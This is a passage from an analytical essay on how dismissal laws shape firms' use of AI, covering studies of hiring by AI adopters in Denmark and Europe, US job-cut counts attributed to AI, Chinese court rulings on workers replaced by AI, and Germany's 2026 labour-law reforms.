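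An AI supplier may be able to avoid the transfer. In *Süzen*, a 1997 case about a school-cleaning contract, the EU's Court of Justice held that a change of contractor counts as a transfer only if the new contractor also takes over significant assets or a major part of the workforce. A supplier that takes on neither the insurer's equipment nor its handlers could fall outside the rule. The handlers would then stay on the insurer's payroll, so the insurer would face the cost of firing them instead of the supplier. Some national laws go further than the EU minimum. Britain's, for example, can cover outsourcing even when no assets or staff would otherwise move.

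Other rules restrict the use of workers who are not regular employees. Georgieff reports that Japan has required equal pay and conditions for agency workers since 2020, that Australia's labour court can now order equal pay for them, and that Mexico has banned agency employment. These changes make agency staff more expensive or unavailable. Governments and courts are also acting against false self-employment, in which a firm hires someone as a freelancer although they work much like an employee. An insurer that replaced its claims handlers with freelancers using AI would risk a court treating the freelancers as employees.

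Rules on agency staff and freelancers are unlikely to cover a company that sells automated claims handling, because the insurer buying the service is not directing an individual worker. Tightening those rules could therefore make AI suppliers more attractive, since insurers would have fewer human alternatives.

If many firms take this route, surveys could understate the use of AI in countries with strict dismissal laws. An insurer may report using no AI while its contractor uses AI to settle thousands of its claims. Part of the gap that Canton and Cette and colleagues found between strict and flexible countries could then arise because contractors run the software for firms in strict countries. To test this, statisticians would need to ask firms about AI in the services they buy as well as the AI they use themselves.

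### Where multinationals do their research

A multinational can choose which country's dismissal law applies to a new activity. *Employment Protection Legislation, Multinational Firms, and Innovation* (Griffith and Macartney, 2014) uses this choice to study two opposing effects of job protection. Secure workers may put more effort into making an innovation succeed, but protection makes them more expensive to replace when an innovation requires new skills.

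The working-paper version, Griffith and Macartney (2010), sets this out in a model. An incremental innovation multiplies productivity by g and lets the firm keep its workers. A radical one multiplies productivity by g², but the firm has to replace all its production workers. The best levels of research effort are:

incremental effort = m × (g − 1/g) × Z

radical effort = [m × (g² − 1/g²) − k × F/g²] × Z

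Here m is how much the firm earns from higher productivity, F is the firing cost per worker and k reflects how many workers it must replace. Z measures how much workers' own effort adds, and it rises with F because workers try harder when their jobs are secure. A higher firing cost therefore always increases incremental research. It also reduces the bracketed term in the second line, so it could increase or reduce radical research. With the values that Griffith and Macartney consider realistic, it reduces radical research if an incremental innovation raises productivity by less than about 82%.

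They tested these predictions on patents from 1,378 subsidiaries of 343 multinationals in 12 countries. To identify radical innovation, they counted how often a patent cited scientific literature instead of other patents. Firms with more of these citations also had larger changes in employment, which fits the assumption that radical innovation requires different workers. They mainly compared subsidiaries of the same multinational, so a company's general research ability cannot explain the result.

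Multinationals patented more in countries with strict dismissal rules, but their science-based patents were more concentrated in countries with loose rules. This is consistent with Saint-Paul's prediction that countries with loose rules specialise in risky new products and those with strict rules in improving mature products. But dismissal law varies only between the 12 countries, and it is closely correlated with other features such as the coverage of collective bargaining. Manera and Uccioli also note that studies separating incremental from radical innovation have reached contrasting results.

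The finding suggests that a multinational might develop a radically new AI system in a country with flexible employment laws and refine it in a country with strict ones. We can infer much less from the finding, or from Saint-Paul's model, about where the company will use the system.

### Factory technology and offshoring

Lamperti, Lavoratori and Castellani (2025), in *Restructuring and layoffs in the Industry 4.0 era*, studied which kinds of job cuts accompany advanced robots, 3D printing and connected devices at 1,888 manufacturers in 19 European countries from 2013 to 2020. Their records of large job cuts contain 545 cases of downsizing, 125 closures and 58 cases of offshoring, which here includes buying the work from a foreign supplier.

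Few firms report which technologies they use, so Lamperti and colleagues estimated each firm's exposure:

exposure = log of the industry's imported technology × log of the firm's physical capital per employee

The study first estimated whether a firm made large-scale job cuts, then what form the cuts took. More exposed firms were less likely to make such cuts. When they did, they were more likely to downsize and less likely to close a site. They also laid off fewer people. Exposure had no statistically significant link with the probability of offshoring.

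The size of these effects is unclear. Lamperti and colleagues say that 10% more exposure lowers the probability of closure by 0.07 percentage points. But their estimate is 0.7 points per unit of exposure, so a 10% increase from the average of about 72 units would lower the probability by about 5 points. The study also includes only 58 cases of offshoring, too few to rule out a meaningful effect on it.

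The study does not include dismissal law, but its country totals allow a rough comparison. Offshoring made up 6% of the recorded job cuts in Germany and 5% in Britain, even though Coatanlem and Coste estimate that cutting a job costs 31 months' salary in Germany and 18 in Britain. The offshoring percentages are weak evidence because they are based on ten German cases and five British ones. A large difference would be surprising anyway, since strict rules discourage firms from moving existing work abroad as well as from automating it.

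### AI instead of offshoring

Cheaper AI could remove the main reason to move routine work abroad. Suppose an insurer has new claims work to assign. A domestic handler costs 60,000 euros a year, a foreign handler costs 25,000, including the expense of managing a distant team, and AI costs 20,000. The foreign handler was the cheapest choice until AI became available. The insurer may now keep the work in its home country without creating many jobs there.

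AI could also encourage offshoring. Lamperti and colleagues point out that connected devices make it easier to manage customer service from countries with lower wages. Software that translates conversations and checks quality could do the same, especially for work that still needs a person. The effect on offshoring therefore depends on whether AI replaces foreign workers or makes them easier to supervise.

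Strict dismissal rules at home could also determine which workers AI replaces in a company that already has staff at home and abroad. In the example, replacing a foreign handler saves about 19,000 euros over five years before firing costs, and replacing a domestic one saves 151,600. The insurer replaces the foreign handler if dismissing that person costs less than the saving. It replaces the domestic handler if dismissal costs 35,000 euros, but not if it costs 155,000. At the higher cost, the home country's law would protect its own workers while AI displaced workers abroad, and domestic employment figures would not include those losses.

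## Jobs, hiring and firm size where AI is already in use

Enough firms now use AI for economists to observe whether adopters dismissed people, waited for them to leave or stopped hiring. Most adopters seem to have kept their current staff. Firms in Denmark did too, even though dismissal is cheap there, so this pattern is weak evidence that strict EPL shields people with jobs at the expense of people looking for one.

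### Staff numbers in firms that use AI

Simply comparing AI users with other firms would be misleading, because successful firms are more likely both to buy AI and to hire. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, tried to avoid this problem with data on more than 12,000 non-financial firms in the EU and the United States. They matched European firms with similar American ones and used the American firms' adoption rate as a measure of how useful AI is to that kind of business. In simplified form, the method has two steps:

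predicted adoption by a European firm = a × adoption rate of its American peers + controls

outcome = b × predicted adoption + controls

The second step leaves out differences in adoption that come from the European firm's own management or recent success.

AI adoption raised output per worker by 4% and did not reduce employment in the short run. Firms could have produced the same output with 3.8% fewer people, but they apparently produced more instead. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the productivity gain to capital deepening (more capital per worker). Adopters also paid higher wages. Investment in software, data and training helped firms get more out of AI.

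The unchanged employment is limited evidence about the effects of dismissal law. American firms decide whether to use AI under loose dismissal rules. If high firing costs stop a European firm from following its American peers, that firm contributes little to the estimate, so the result mainly describes firms that could adopt AI without an expensive restructuring. A worldwide boom in one industry could also raise both American adoption and European hiring, which would hide some job losses.

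In *Artificial Intelligence: friend or foe for hiring in Europe today?*, Lebastard and Sondermann (2026) analysed answers about AI and hiring that about 5,300 euro area firms gave in a European Central Bank (ECB) survey in 2025. They compared firms of similar size and age in the same country and sector, and allowed for changes in sales, profits and investment. Overall, firms that used AI were no more likely to add or cut jobs than firms that did not. Firms that used it heavily were about 4% more likely to take on staff, and firms that invested in it were nearly 2% more likely. Small firms accounted for this difference, while AI had no effect on employment in large ones.

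The result for heavy users is based on few firms. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, 7% of euro area businesses used AI intensively, which would be about 370 firms in a sample of this size.

Hiring and layoffs depended more on what firms used AI for than on whether they used it. Firms that used it for research and innovation hired more, while firms that used it to reduce labour costs hired less and laid off more people. Those cutting labour costs made up 15% of AI users, or about a tenth of all firms. Most euro area countries restrict dismissal far more than the United States does, but their laws have not stopped firms that want to save labour from laying people off.

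*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years. If so, there have been few AI-related job cuts so far to which firing costs would apply.

In a global survey by S&P Global, the share of firms reporting that AI had led to job losses over the past year exceeded the share reporting job gains from AI by 5 percentage points. More than a quarter of German firms expect AI to lead to job cuts within five years, according to an Ifo Institute study reported by RTÉ.

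### Slower hiring in Denmark

Payroll records show much more than a survey question about whether staff numbers went up or down. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *Prompting Change*, linked a Danish survey of firms' technology to monthly records of hiring, departures and pay. The three economists work at Denmark's central bank, and their data cover about 4,000 firms and 800,000 workers from 2018 to 2025. They compared firms that first adopted AI in 2023 with firms that never did:

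staff relative to the firm's earlier trend = industry effect + size effect + month effect + β × (1 if the firm adopted in 2023, otherwise 0)

Over two years, the adopters' employment fell to about 8% below trend compared with similar firms. The shortfall came from reduced hiring; departures did not rise. It was concentrated among workers under 30, highly educated workers and people in occupations where AI can assist with much of the work. Average wages did not change.

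Employment grew in both groups of Danish firms, but more slowly among adopters, which reduces the apparent conflict with the ECB survey. A firm that grew by 2% when its earlier trend was 6% would count as hiring in the ECB survey but as growing below trend in the Danish data.

The size of the Danish effect is uncertain. When Bonin and colleagues reweighted the non-adopters to resemble the adopters before 2023, the shortfall rose to about 14%. But the method could also overstate the effect. A firm that expanded unusually fast after the pandemic and then returned to normal growth would fall below its old trend even if AI had no effect. Adopters and non-adopters did not diverge before 2023, but this is only partly reassuring, because subtracting each firm's earlier trend automatically removes most such differences.

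Another Danish study using administrative records found no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) could rule out changes in earnings or hours larger than 2% two years after chatbot adoption, as Esposito and Zhang (2026) note in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*. Part of the difference may come from how the studies define adoption, since AI in firms includes more than chatbots. Even so, the 8% is only one of several estimates.

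Even if the 8% is right, it has not visibly reduced employment in Denmark as a whole. Industries with many adopters did not reduce total employment, because firms without AI grew. Young people's employment also did not clearly diverge from older workers'. Bonin and colleagues suggest that AI is spreading slowly enough, relative to normal job turnover, for people to find work elsewhere.

### What announced job cuts can show

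Employers' own reports suggest much larger effects. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, surveys lawyers, personnel managers and executives across Europe. The share of employers that had cut staff because of actual or expected AI use rose from 13% in 2025 to 28% in 2026, and the share that had reduced hiring rose from 13% to 32%, according to Irish Legal News' *Littler Survey shows European employers face uncertain outlook*. Littler's *2026 European Employer Survey Report* (2026) draws on nearly 500 responses from August and September.

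The apparent doubling depends on whether the count includes cuts in progress. Littler's *2025 European Employer Survey Report* (2025) put the share that had cut staff or were doing so at 26%, so the 13% must leave out unfinished cuts. Littler's *Annual Employer Survey Report 2026* (2026), which covers the United States, also includes cuts in progress.

| Response to AI | Europe, 2025 | United States, 2026 | Europe, 2026 |
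|---|---|---|---|
| Have cut staff | 13% | – | 28% |
| Have cut staff or are doing so | 26% | 15% | – |
| Have reduced hiring | 13% | – | 32% |
| Have reduced hiring or are doing so | 28% | 20% | – |

If the employers that were cutting staff in 2025 finished, the share with completed cuts would have reached 26% without any new employer deciding to cut. Most of the rise could therefore come from employers finishing cuts they had already started, but the survey can't confirm this because it doesn't follow the same employers from year to year.

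The best-known US count of job cuts attributed to AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. US employers cited AI for 142,393 announced job cuts from January to November 2026, which was 21% of all announced cuts and 2.6 times the number over the same period in 2025 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*).

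Total announced job cuts fell over the same period, from 1,170,821 to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). This doesn't show that AI is harmless, because much of the decline came from government cuts, which were exceptionally high in 2025 and then fell by 92%. Excluding government, cuts fell by about a quarter instead of 41%. Technology companies, which announced more cuts than any other industry, increased theirs by 16%.

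The count is also very uneven from month to month, although firms did not adopt AI in similar bursts. Employers attributed 112,713 cuts to AI in the first seven months of the year, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). November added 20,992, more than 16 times the October figure, as the Chinese financial site 中财网 reported in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That leaves fewer than 9,000 for August, September and October together.

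A single company's plan can produce a jump like November's. Ohio-based Procter & Gamble said in November 2026 that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Announced cuts in Ohio rose to 15,790 that month from 1,380 a year earlier, so the plan probably accounts for most of the Ohio cuts and perhaps for much of the month's AI total. At 10% attrition a year, the company could cut the workforce by 30% in about three and a half years without dismissing anyone, but the count would still include the whole reduction as job cuts in November 2026.

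Employers' explanations are also weak evidence because Challenger records what companies say, and nobody checks whether AI did the work of the people who left. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is modernising. Companies also attribute cuts to AI that they expect to use but do not use yet. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the mass replacement of workers was not visible in labour data.

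Employers can also have incentives to understate AI's role in layoffs. Since 2025, New York has asked employers to disclose on official layoff notices whether AI played a part. According to Giella, no employer cited AI on these notices in the following year, though many companies were citing it publicly. Employers have little reason to volunteer the information without clear guidance on what counts.

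Some of the cuts may not last. Stan (2026) reports in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* that the research firm Forrester found that 55% of employers regretted cutting jobs for AI. Forrester expects companies to quietly rehire for half of those jobs, offshore or at lower pay. If so, some employers dismissed people before they knew whether the technology would work. High firing costs would have given them more reason to wait.

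### Do newcomers pay for strict protection?

When dismissal is expensive, a firm has more reason to save labour by leaving jobs unfilled. One way to test this is to measure how much of the reduction comes from hiring:

newcomers' share of the adjustment = fall in hiring / (fall in hiring + rise in departures)

If strict employment protection laws shift the loss from current staff to newcomers, this share should be higher in Germany or Italy than in Denmark or the United States.

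The Danish share is already close to 100%, since adopters hired less and departures did not rise, so stricter rules could hardly increase it. Danish firms evidently had reasons other than firing costs to keep their current staff, such as the staff's knowledge of the firm or the time it takes to learn what AI can do.

Ordinary attrition can also cover an 8% reduction almost anywhere. A firm that loses 20% of its staff each year can shrink by 8% in less than five months if it stops hiring, and one that loses 5% needs about 20 months. The law should make more difference when a firm wants to halve a department. AI adopters have rarely made reductions of that size, so the existing data can't show how strict rules would distribute larger job losses.

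Young Americans also seem to be faring worse, even though their employers can dismiss older staff at will. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed work. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks instead of helping people do them. Esposito and Zhang cite a monthly tracker by the data firm Revelio Labs, which put the gap at 20% for the youngest workers and 7% for workers of all ages by August 2026.

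These gaps are between occupations, so they could reflect other changes that hit exposed occupations after 2022, such as higher interest rates or the end of the pandemic boom in technology hiring. The title of a 2026 paper by Frank and colleagues, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, points to the same problem. But if AI is even partly responsible, newcomers can bear much of the loss even where no dismissal law protects senior workers.

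There is less comparable evidence from countries with stricter employment protection. The best historical case is Germany. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) covers industrial robots there between 1994 and 2014. Regions whose industries installed many robots lost manufacturing jobs but gained a similar number in business services. Existing manufacturing workers were no more likely to lose their jobs. Most stayed with their employer, many in a different occupation. The decline in manufacturing jobs came entirely from fewer openings for young people entering the labour market.

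High firing costs should have this effect, with firms redeploying existing employees and opening fewer vacancies for everyone else. But all German regions share the same dismissal law, so the study can't show that the law caused the pattern. Works councils, a strong training system and the value of experienced industrial workers could have had the same effect. The similar pattern in Denmark makes these explanations more plausible.

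Counting only actions in progress, Littler's surveys found about 11 European employers reducing hiring for every 10 cutting staff, compared with 13 for every 10 in the United States. Europe's stricter employment protection should have made its ratio higher than the American one. The comparison is rough, because the surveys took place several months apart and a European "workforce reduction" may consist largely of voluntary departures.

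Differences within Europe don't follow dismissal costs closely either. In 2025, 79% of Italian employers had reassessed job responsibilities because of AI, were doing so or were considering it, compared with 77% in Britain, 72% in Spain, 64% in France and 54% in Germany. Italy and Britain had similar shares despite very different restructuring costs, though the samples for single countries are small.

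A broader study, not specific to AI, supports the view that strict rules discourage hiring. The University of Marburg's *New Working Paper* (2026) summarises research by Koman, Schaefer, Udoieva-Wagner and Rapp on OECD countries, using 164,048 yearly observations of firms. After EPL became stricter, firms' employment followed their output less closely, and they employed fewer people overall. They also invested more, especially in labour-intensive industries. Bentolila and Bertola's model also predicted steadier employment, but at a slightly higher level. If the newer result is right, stricter EPL prevents more jobs than it saves.

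Strict EPL may affect how much newcomers suffer more than it affects how firms divide the loss. In an invented example, two countries have 1,000 jobs each, and AI leads firms in each to leave 20 openings unfilled in a year. Newcomers lose a tenth of their openings in the country where 200 jobs normally change hands each year, and a quarter in the country where only 80 do. Danish graduates whom AI-using firms did not hire apparently found work at other firms. Italian graduates in the same position would have fewer vacancies to try, because strict rules reduce both quits and dismissals.

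To test this, economists would need to measure young people's hiring in AI-exposed occupations the same way in countries with strict and flexible employment protection laws. At a June 2026 workshop in Brussels, economists and officials ranked vacancies for junior staff among the four most important indicators for the EU to follow. Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026) argue in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* that the EU still needs a harmonised system for collecting such data.

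### Which firms are gaining

The first of the two earlier predictions about market concentration was that strict rules weaken incumbents, and the second was that they protect them.

So far, size has been an advantage in Europe. The productivity gains that Aldasoro and colleagues found were concentrated in medium and large firms. In *Adopting and investing in AI*, Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues (2026) found that large firms, young firms and those with stock-market or venture-capital funding adopted AI more often in the euro area. Firms that already used AI also planned to devote a larger share of their investment to it, so early adopters could increase their lead. This suggests that firing costs are not the main influence on which firms benefit, since large established firms in Europe should then have gained least.

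The law may still reduce their lead, since Canton found that AI use rises less steeply with firm size where collective dismissal is harder.

Firms can become more productive with AI and still lose market share. If the Danish adopters' staff fell to 8% below trend and each worker produced 4% more, the average gain in Aldasoro and colleagues' study, their output would be about 4% below trend. Either AI raised productivity in these firms by much more than 4%, or they lost market share to firms without it. The Danish balance-sheet data end in 2024, so they can't yet show which. Employment figures can't substitute for sales data, because a firm that replaces hiring with AI can gain customers while its share of jobs shrinks.

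### Size thresholds

Laws that apply only from a certain number of employees provide direct evidence on how labour rules affect firm size. In France, many obligations begin at 50 employees, including a works council and a social plan for larger redundancies. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* and found that unusually many stopped just below 50 employees. From the shape of this cluster, they estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

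The French rules caused a welfare loss of 3.4% of GDP given how rigid wages were, and the loss would have been 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Workers lost the most and large firms lost somewhat, while small firms gained because they avoided the rules and faced weaker competition. The rules made the economy less productive, but they also kept large firms from taking more of the market.

AI can help firms below the 50-employee threshold grow by serving more customers without hiring a fiftieth person. So far, the measured productivity gains are too small for this to matter much. With the average gain of 4%, 49 people produce as much as 51 did before. A new firm that builds its work around AI might gain far more. The French estimate covers many obligations besides dismissal rules, so it is an upper limit on what changing those rules alone could achieve.

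### New firms and earlier automation

Esposito and Zhang studied incumbents and entrants in the United States as computers spread. By 1998, firms that had entered since 1978 provided 42% of payroll jobs. From 1982 to 1998, brand-new firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost a net average of almost a million.

These totals overstate how important entrants were to automation, because a firm in its first year can only add jobs, and new firms build up a large share of employment over any twenty years, with or without a new technology. Comparing industries is more informative. Esposito and Zhang measured how exposed each of 84 industries was to automation patents and followed old and new firms separately. The table shows the employment changes associated with one standard deviation more exposure, in percentage points of the industry's 1978 employment. Standard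 errors are in brackets, and an estimate is usually convincing only if it is at least about twice its standard error.

| | By 1982 | By 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in firms that existed before 1977 | −5.0 (1.8) | −9.4 (6.6) |
| Employment in firms that entered later | +0.8 (1.3) | +5.9 (7.2) |

Incumbents in exposed industries clearly shrank early on. Entrants may have made up part of the loss later, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure. The exposure measure also uses patents from the 1980s themselves, so it partly reflects how those industries developed.

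American firms could cut staff cheaply for most of this period, apart from the court rulings that limited dismissal at will. Even so, incumbents lost ground to entrants, so if new firms gain on old ones in Europe as AI spreads, dismissal law will not necessarily be the reason. Strict rules would probably make incumbents shrink more slowly, leaving newcomers to face established rivals that still had most of their staff.

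AI appears to be encouraging people to start firms. Esposito and Zhang cite two 2026 studies of industries where AI can help with founding a company. Marchesi and Tang found over 10% more new firms in industries where AI could help more, and Bena, Bian and Giannetti found about 20% more start-ups, which were also smaller than before. The first prediction depends on small entrants like these.

US data up to early 2026 show no clear effect of AI on employment. Industries more exposed to language models had no more job creation at new workplaces than others in their sector. Existing workplaces in more exposed industries lost slightly more jobs, but the difference of 1.1 percentage points was smaller than its standard error of 1.9. Esposito and Zhang note that these figures would look the same whether AI was spreading slowly or having no effect. In their model, a sudden improvement in AI reduces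 paid working hours by 4.6%, but the same improvement spread over seven years reduces them by only about 0.2% before they recover.

Evidence on how employment protection laws affect firm entry is still divided, and studies of the American good-faith rulings reached conflicting results. The French thresholds affected growth more clearly than entry, and they limited large firms as well as small ones.

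There is little support for the first prediction, that firing costs help new firms built around AI take over markets, since Europe's medium and large firms have gained most so far. The evidence fits the second prediction somewhat better, but mainly because strict rules discourage firms from growing, which holds back potential market leaders as well as their challengers. If concentration rises, the cause seems more likely to be large firms' advantage in data, money and skilled staff than protection from dismissal law. Strict EPL could even slow that rise, while keeping productive firms smaller than they would otherwise be.

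## Court rulings and legislation on dismissals caused by AI

Most studies measure employment protection as an index score or a number of months' pay. Laws that look equally strict on such a measure can restrict employers in different ways. A court can refuse to accept AI as a reason for dismissal, a statute can set the amount an employer must pay to end a contract, a works council can delay new software, and a disclosure rule can require a firm to report why it is cutting jobs. Recent cases and bills in China, Germany and the United States provide examples of all four.

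### Two Chinese workers replaced by AI

In November 2022, a man the court calls only Zhou joined a Hangzhou technology company as a quality assurance supervisor, at 25,000 yuan a month (about $3,640). He matched users' questions with large language models and filtered out illegal or private content. Language models later took over this work, and the company offered him a lower-level job at 15,000 yuan a month. When Zhou refused, the company ended his contract, citing restructuring and reduced staffing needs, and offered him 311,695 yuan in compensation.

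Zhou asked an arbitration panel for more and won. The company sued in a district court in August 2025, lost, and appealed to the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, which also found the dismissal unlawful. That court published the case on 28 April 2026 as one of several "typical examples" involving AI companies and their workers, according to *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*, an article on a Hangzhou government website.

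An earlier case in Beijing concerned a man who had collected map data by hand since July 2009. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), his employer switched to AI-driven collection in early 2024, abolished his department and dismissed him late that year. He too won before an arbitration panel and two courts, and Beijing's labour bureau published the case in December 2025.

Both disputes were decided under the same provision of China's Labour Contract Law. It lets an employer dismiss someone if a major change in the objective circumstances behind the contract has made the contract impossible to perform and the two sides can't agree on new terms. The Beijing courts asked whether the change was beyond the employer's control and impossible to foresee, and decided that adopting AI was neither. The company had chosen to adopt it to keep up with the market, and by dismissing the employee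 it had passed an ordinary business risk on to him. The Hangzhou court held that a major change typically means something like a relocation or a merger. *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (Pak, 2026) reports that the court also found that the company's reasons did not amount to downsizing or operational difficulties.

In this reasoning, the argument about foresight is weaker than the argument about control. Hardly anyone who signed a contract in 2009 to collect map data could have expected AI to do the job, but a firm decides when to adopt AI and can often time the change to suit its employees.

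The Beijing employer also couldn't show that it had tried to agree on new terms, and the Hangzhou employer had proposed a 40% pay cut, which the court considered unreasonable. An employer that offered a comparable job would have a better case, but on the courts' reasoning it would still lack a valid ground under this provision.

### What Chinese employers may still do

A Chinese employer can still adopt AI and reduce its staff. Taylor Wessing advises employers to negotiate contract changes, retrain employees or move them to other jobs. It also notes that the two sides can always agree to end the contract.

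The law also lists major technological innovation among the grounds for collective redundancies. A firm can use this route if it needs to cut at least 20 people, or a tenth of its workforce, and still needs to after trying to change their contracts. It must consult the union or the staff 30 days in advance and report its plan to the labour authorities. The Hangzhou court's summary, as reported in *Chinese court rules firms can’t lay off workers on AI grounds* (Swezey, 2026), is therefore too broad in stating that companies cannot unilaterally lay people off or cut their pay because of technological progress. A company that automates a whole department has a legal route that a company replacing one supervisor usually lacks. In most OECD countries, collective dismissals are harder to carry out than individual ones.

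Neither ruling binds other courts. Swezey describes the Hangzhou decision as building on a precedent, but China has no general system of binding precedent, and the only cases courts must consider are "guiding cases" that the Supreme People's Court selects. Local authorities publish typical cases to show how they expect similar disputes to be decided. Arbitrators and judges in Hangzhou and Beijing will probably follow them, but courts elsewhere may disagree. The Beijing decision also relied on guidance that the city's High Court and arbitration commission had issued in April 2024.

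The test of valid grounds mainly makes dismissal more expensive rather than preventing it. Chinese severance is generally one month's pay per year of service, and a worker dismissed unlawfully is owed double that unless they ask for the job back instead. The Beijing employee had served for about fifteen and a half years, so he was due roughly 15 months' pay if his dismissal was lawful and 31 if it was not. In the earlier break-even example, dismissal stops being worthwhile for the firm when it costs about 30 months' pay, so a ruling against the firm would be just enough to make the replacement unprofitable.

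The ruling matters much less for employees with short tenures. Zhou had worked for his company for less than three years, so double severance would have been about six months' salary. The reported offer was worth about 12.5 months' salary, which suggests it included something else, such as bonuses.

### Germany's plan for high earners

In Germany, courts usually accept a decision to automate as a valid business reason for dismissal. They focus on whether the job has really disappeared, whether the firm had another one free, and whether it chose fairly whom to dismiss. If the employer fails on any of these points, the worker remains employed. The employer can ask the court to end the employment in return for severance, but must show that further cooperation would not serve the business, and courts rarely accept that argument.

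In July 2026 the governing coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats agreed to drop that condition for high earners. Its 34-point plan, the Bundesregierung's *Ein Programm für Aufschwung und Beschäftigung* (2026), covers people who earn more than 1.75 times the ceiling for state pension contributions:

1.75 × 101,400 euros = 177,450 euros a year

The proposal is modeled on a 2019 rule for bank employees whose decisions can expose their bank to large risks. An employer would still have to give notice and defend the dismissal in court, according to *High Earners and Unfair Dismissal* (2026) by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. If the court found the dismissal valid, the employee would have no automatic right to severance. If it found the dismissal invalid, the employer could still have the contract ended without giving a reason, and the court would set the payment. The usual limit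 is 12 months' earnings, according to National Law Review's *Germany’s 2026 Labor Law Reforms* (2026). It rises to 15 months for employees aged 50 or over with 15 years' service, and to 18 months for those aged 55 or over with 20 years.

The contract would end on the date a valid dismissal would have ended it, so the employer would no longer owe wages for the months the case took. Littler points out that employers would also no longer risk having to take the person back. Since most cases settle, the plan would probably change settlements more than judgments. A high earner who could win at most 12 to 18 months' pay in court would have little chance of negotiating a settlement of 30 months' pay.

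Some of that risk would remain, however, because the new rule would help employers only when the dismissal's sole defect was an inadequate reason. An employer that consulted the works council incorrectly, made a mistake in a collective redundancy notice or left out an original signature would still have to keep the employee.

On 18 November 2026, the cabinet approved a bill to enact the plan, according to *Kündigungsschutzreform* (2026), but the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, still has to pass it. The government wants the law to take effect at the start of 2027. The bill adds a twelve-month transition period, so employers could use the high-earner rule in 2028 at the earliest.

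### How this compares with targeted flexicurity

Like Coatanlem and Coste's "targeted flexicurity", the German plan would loosen dismissal rules only for high earners. It would cover only about 0.27% of employees, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Kritik an Schweitzers Reformplänen für Arbeitsmarkt* (2026). The average salary at Infineon, the German chipmaker in Coatanlem and Coste's data, was 67,000 euros, so most of the staff on a failed chip project would keep their present protection.

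Dismissal would also remain slower and more expensive than in the countries that Coatanlem and Coste admire. They estimate that large Danish companies pay about 3 months' salary per job, while a German court could award up to 18 months' pay. The employer would still have to litigate or settle with each person who sued.

The other half of flexicurity is help in finding new work. The coalition promises more retraining and a tax break on severance, which would be larger the sooner someone started a new job. Unlike the high-earner rule, the tax break has no income threshold in the plan. According to Orrick's *German Government Reform Package* (2026), it should make voluntary departures more attractive. A firm could then persuade the same person to leave with a smaller payment, because less tax would be taken from it. The tax break could therefore speed up AI adoption at an insurer whose claims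 handlers earn 60,000 euros, which is too little for the high-earner rule to apply.

### Fixed-term contracts of up to four years

The bill would also loosen the rules on fixed-term contracts that employers can offer without giving a reason, a change that affects many more people. German employers can normally use these contracts for at most two years, with up to three extensions. For anyone hired by the end of 2030, the bill would raise these limits to four years and six extensions. It would also relax the ban on using such contracts for former employees. In 2025 about 790,000 people started on them, or 18.5% of new hires covered by social insurance, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *18,5 Prozent sachgrundlose Befristungen bei Neueinstellungen* (2026).

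The government says the longer limit on fixed-term contracts is meant to make hiring easier, and the earlier example shows how it might. The risk of an expensive dismissal added 7,750 euros a year to the cost of a new permanent employee. A fixed-term contract removes that risk, so the highest price at which the firm would choose AI for a vacant job falls from 67,750 euros to 60,000. But the longer limit also allows a firm to employ someone until its AI is good enough and then let the contract lapse. A person hired in December 2030 could remain on a fixed-term contract until the end of 2034.

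Trade unions object mainly for this reason. Frank Werneke, who leads the service union Verdi, told the news agency dpa that many young employees would have to spend twice as long in insecure jobs. Anja Piel of the German Trade Union Confederation (DGB) said that neither the longer contracts nor the looser dismissal rules were needed. The employers' association BDA welcomed both changes.

Spain's experience gives the unions some support. When Spain restricted temporary contracts in 2022, employers created more permanent jobs and total employment changed little. If loosening restrictions has the opposite effect, Germany will get more temporary jobs but little growth in total employment. The German response could be smaller, though, because Spain relied far more on temporary work than Germany does.

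### What German works councils can require

Germany's Works Constitution Act applies before dismissal law does, while the employer is still planning an AI system. The employer must tell the works council about its plans in good time and discuss the consequences for staff. The council can bring in an outside expert at the firm's expense, and since 2021 the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess AI.

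These rights can't stop a project, but an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor how employees behave or perform. This includes most software that records what its users do. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. Until then, the council can ask a court to stop the employer from using the system.

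A Hamburg labour court showed the limits of this power in January 2024, when it refused a works council's request to make an employer stop staff from using ChatGPT. The employees used it in a browser through their own accounts, and the employer couldn't see what they did there, so the court found that the employer was not monitoring them. A German insurer can let its staff try a chatbot in this way much sooner than it can introduce a system that processes claims and records who handled each one. This could be one reason why strict labour rules are more clearly linked to extensive AI use than to first use.

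If the system leads to large job cuts, a company with more than 20 employees must also negotiate with its works council over whether and how to make them. The council can insist on a social plan.

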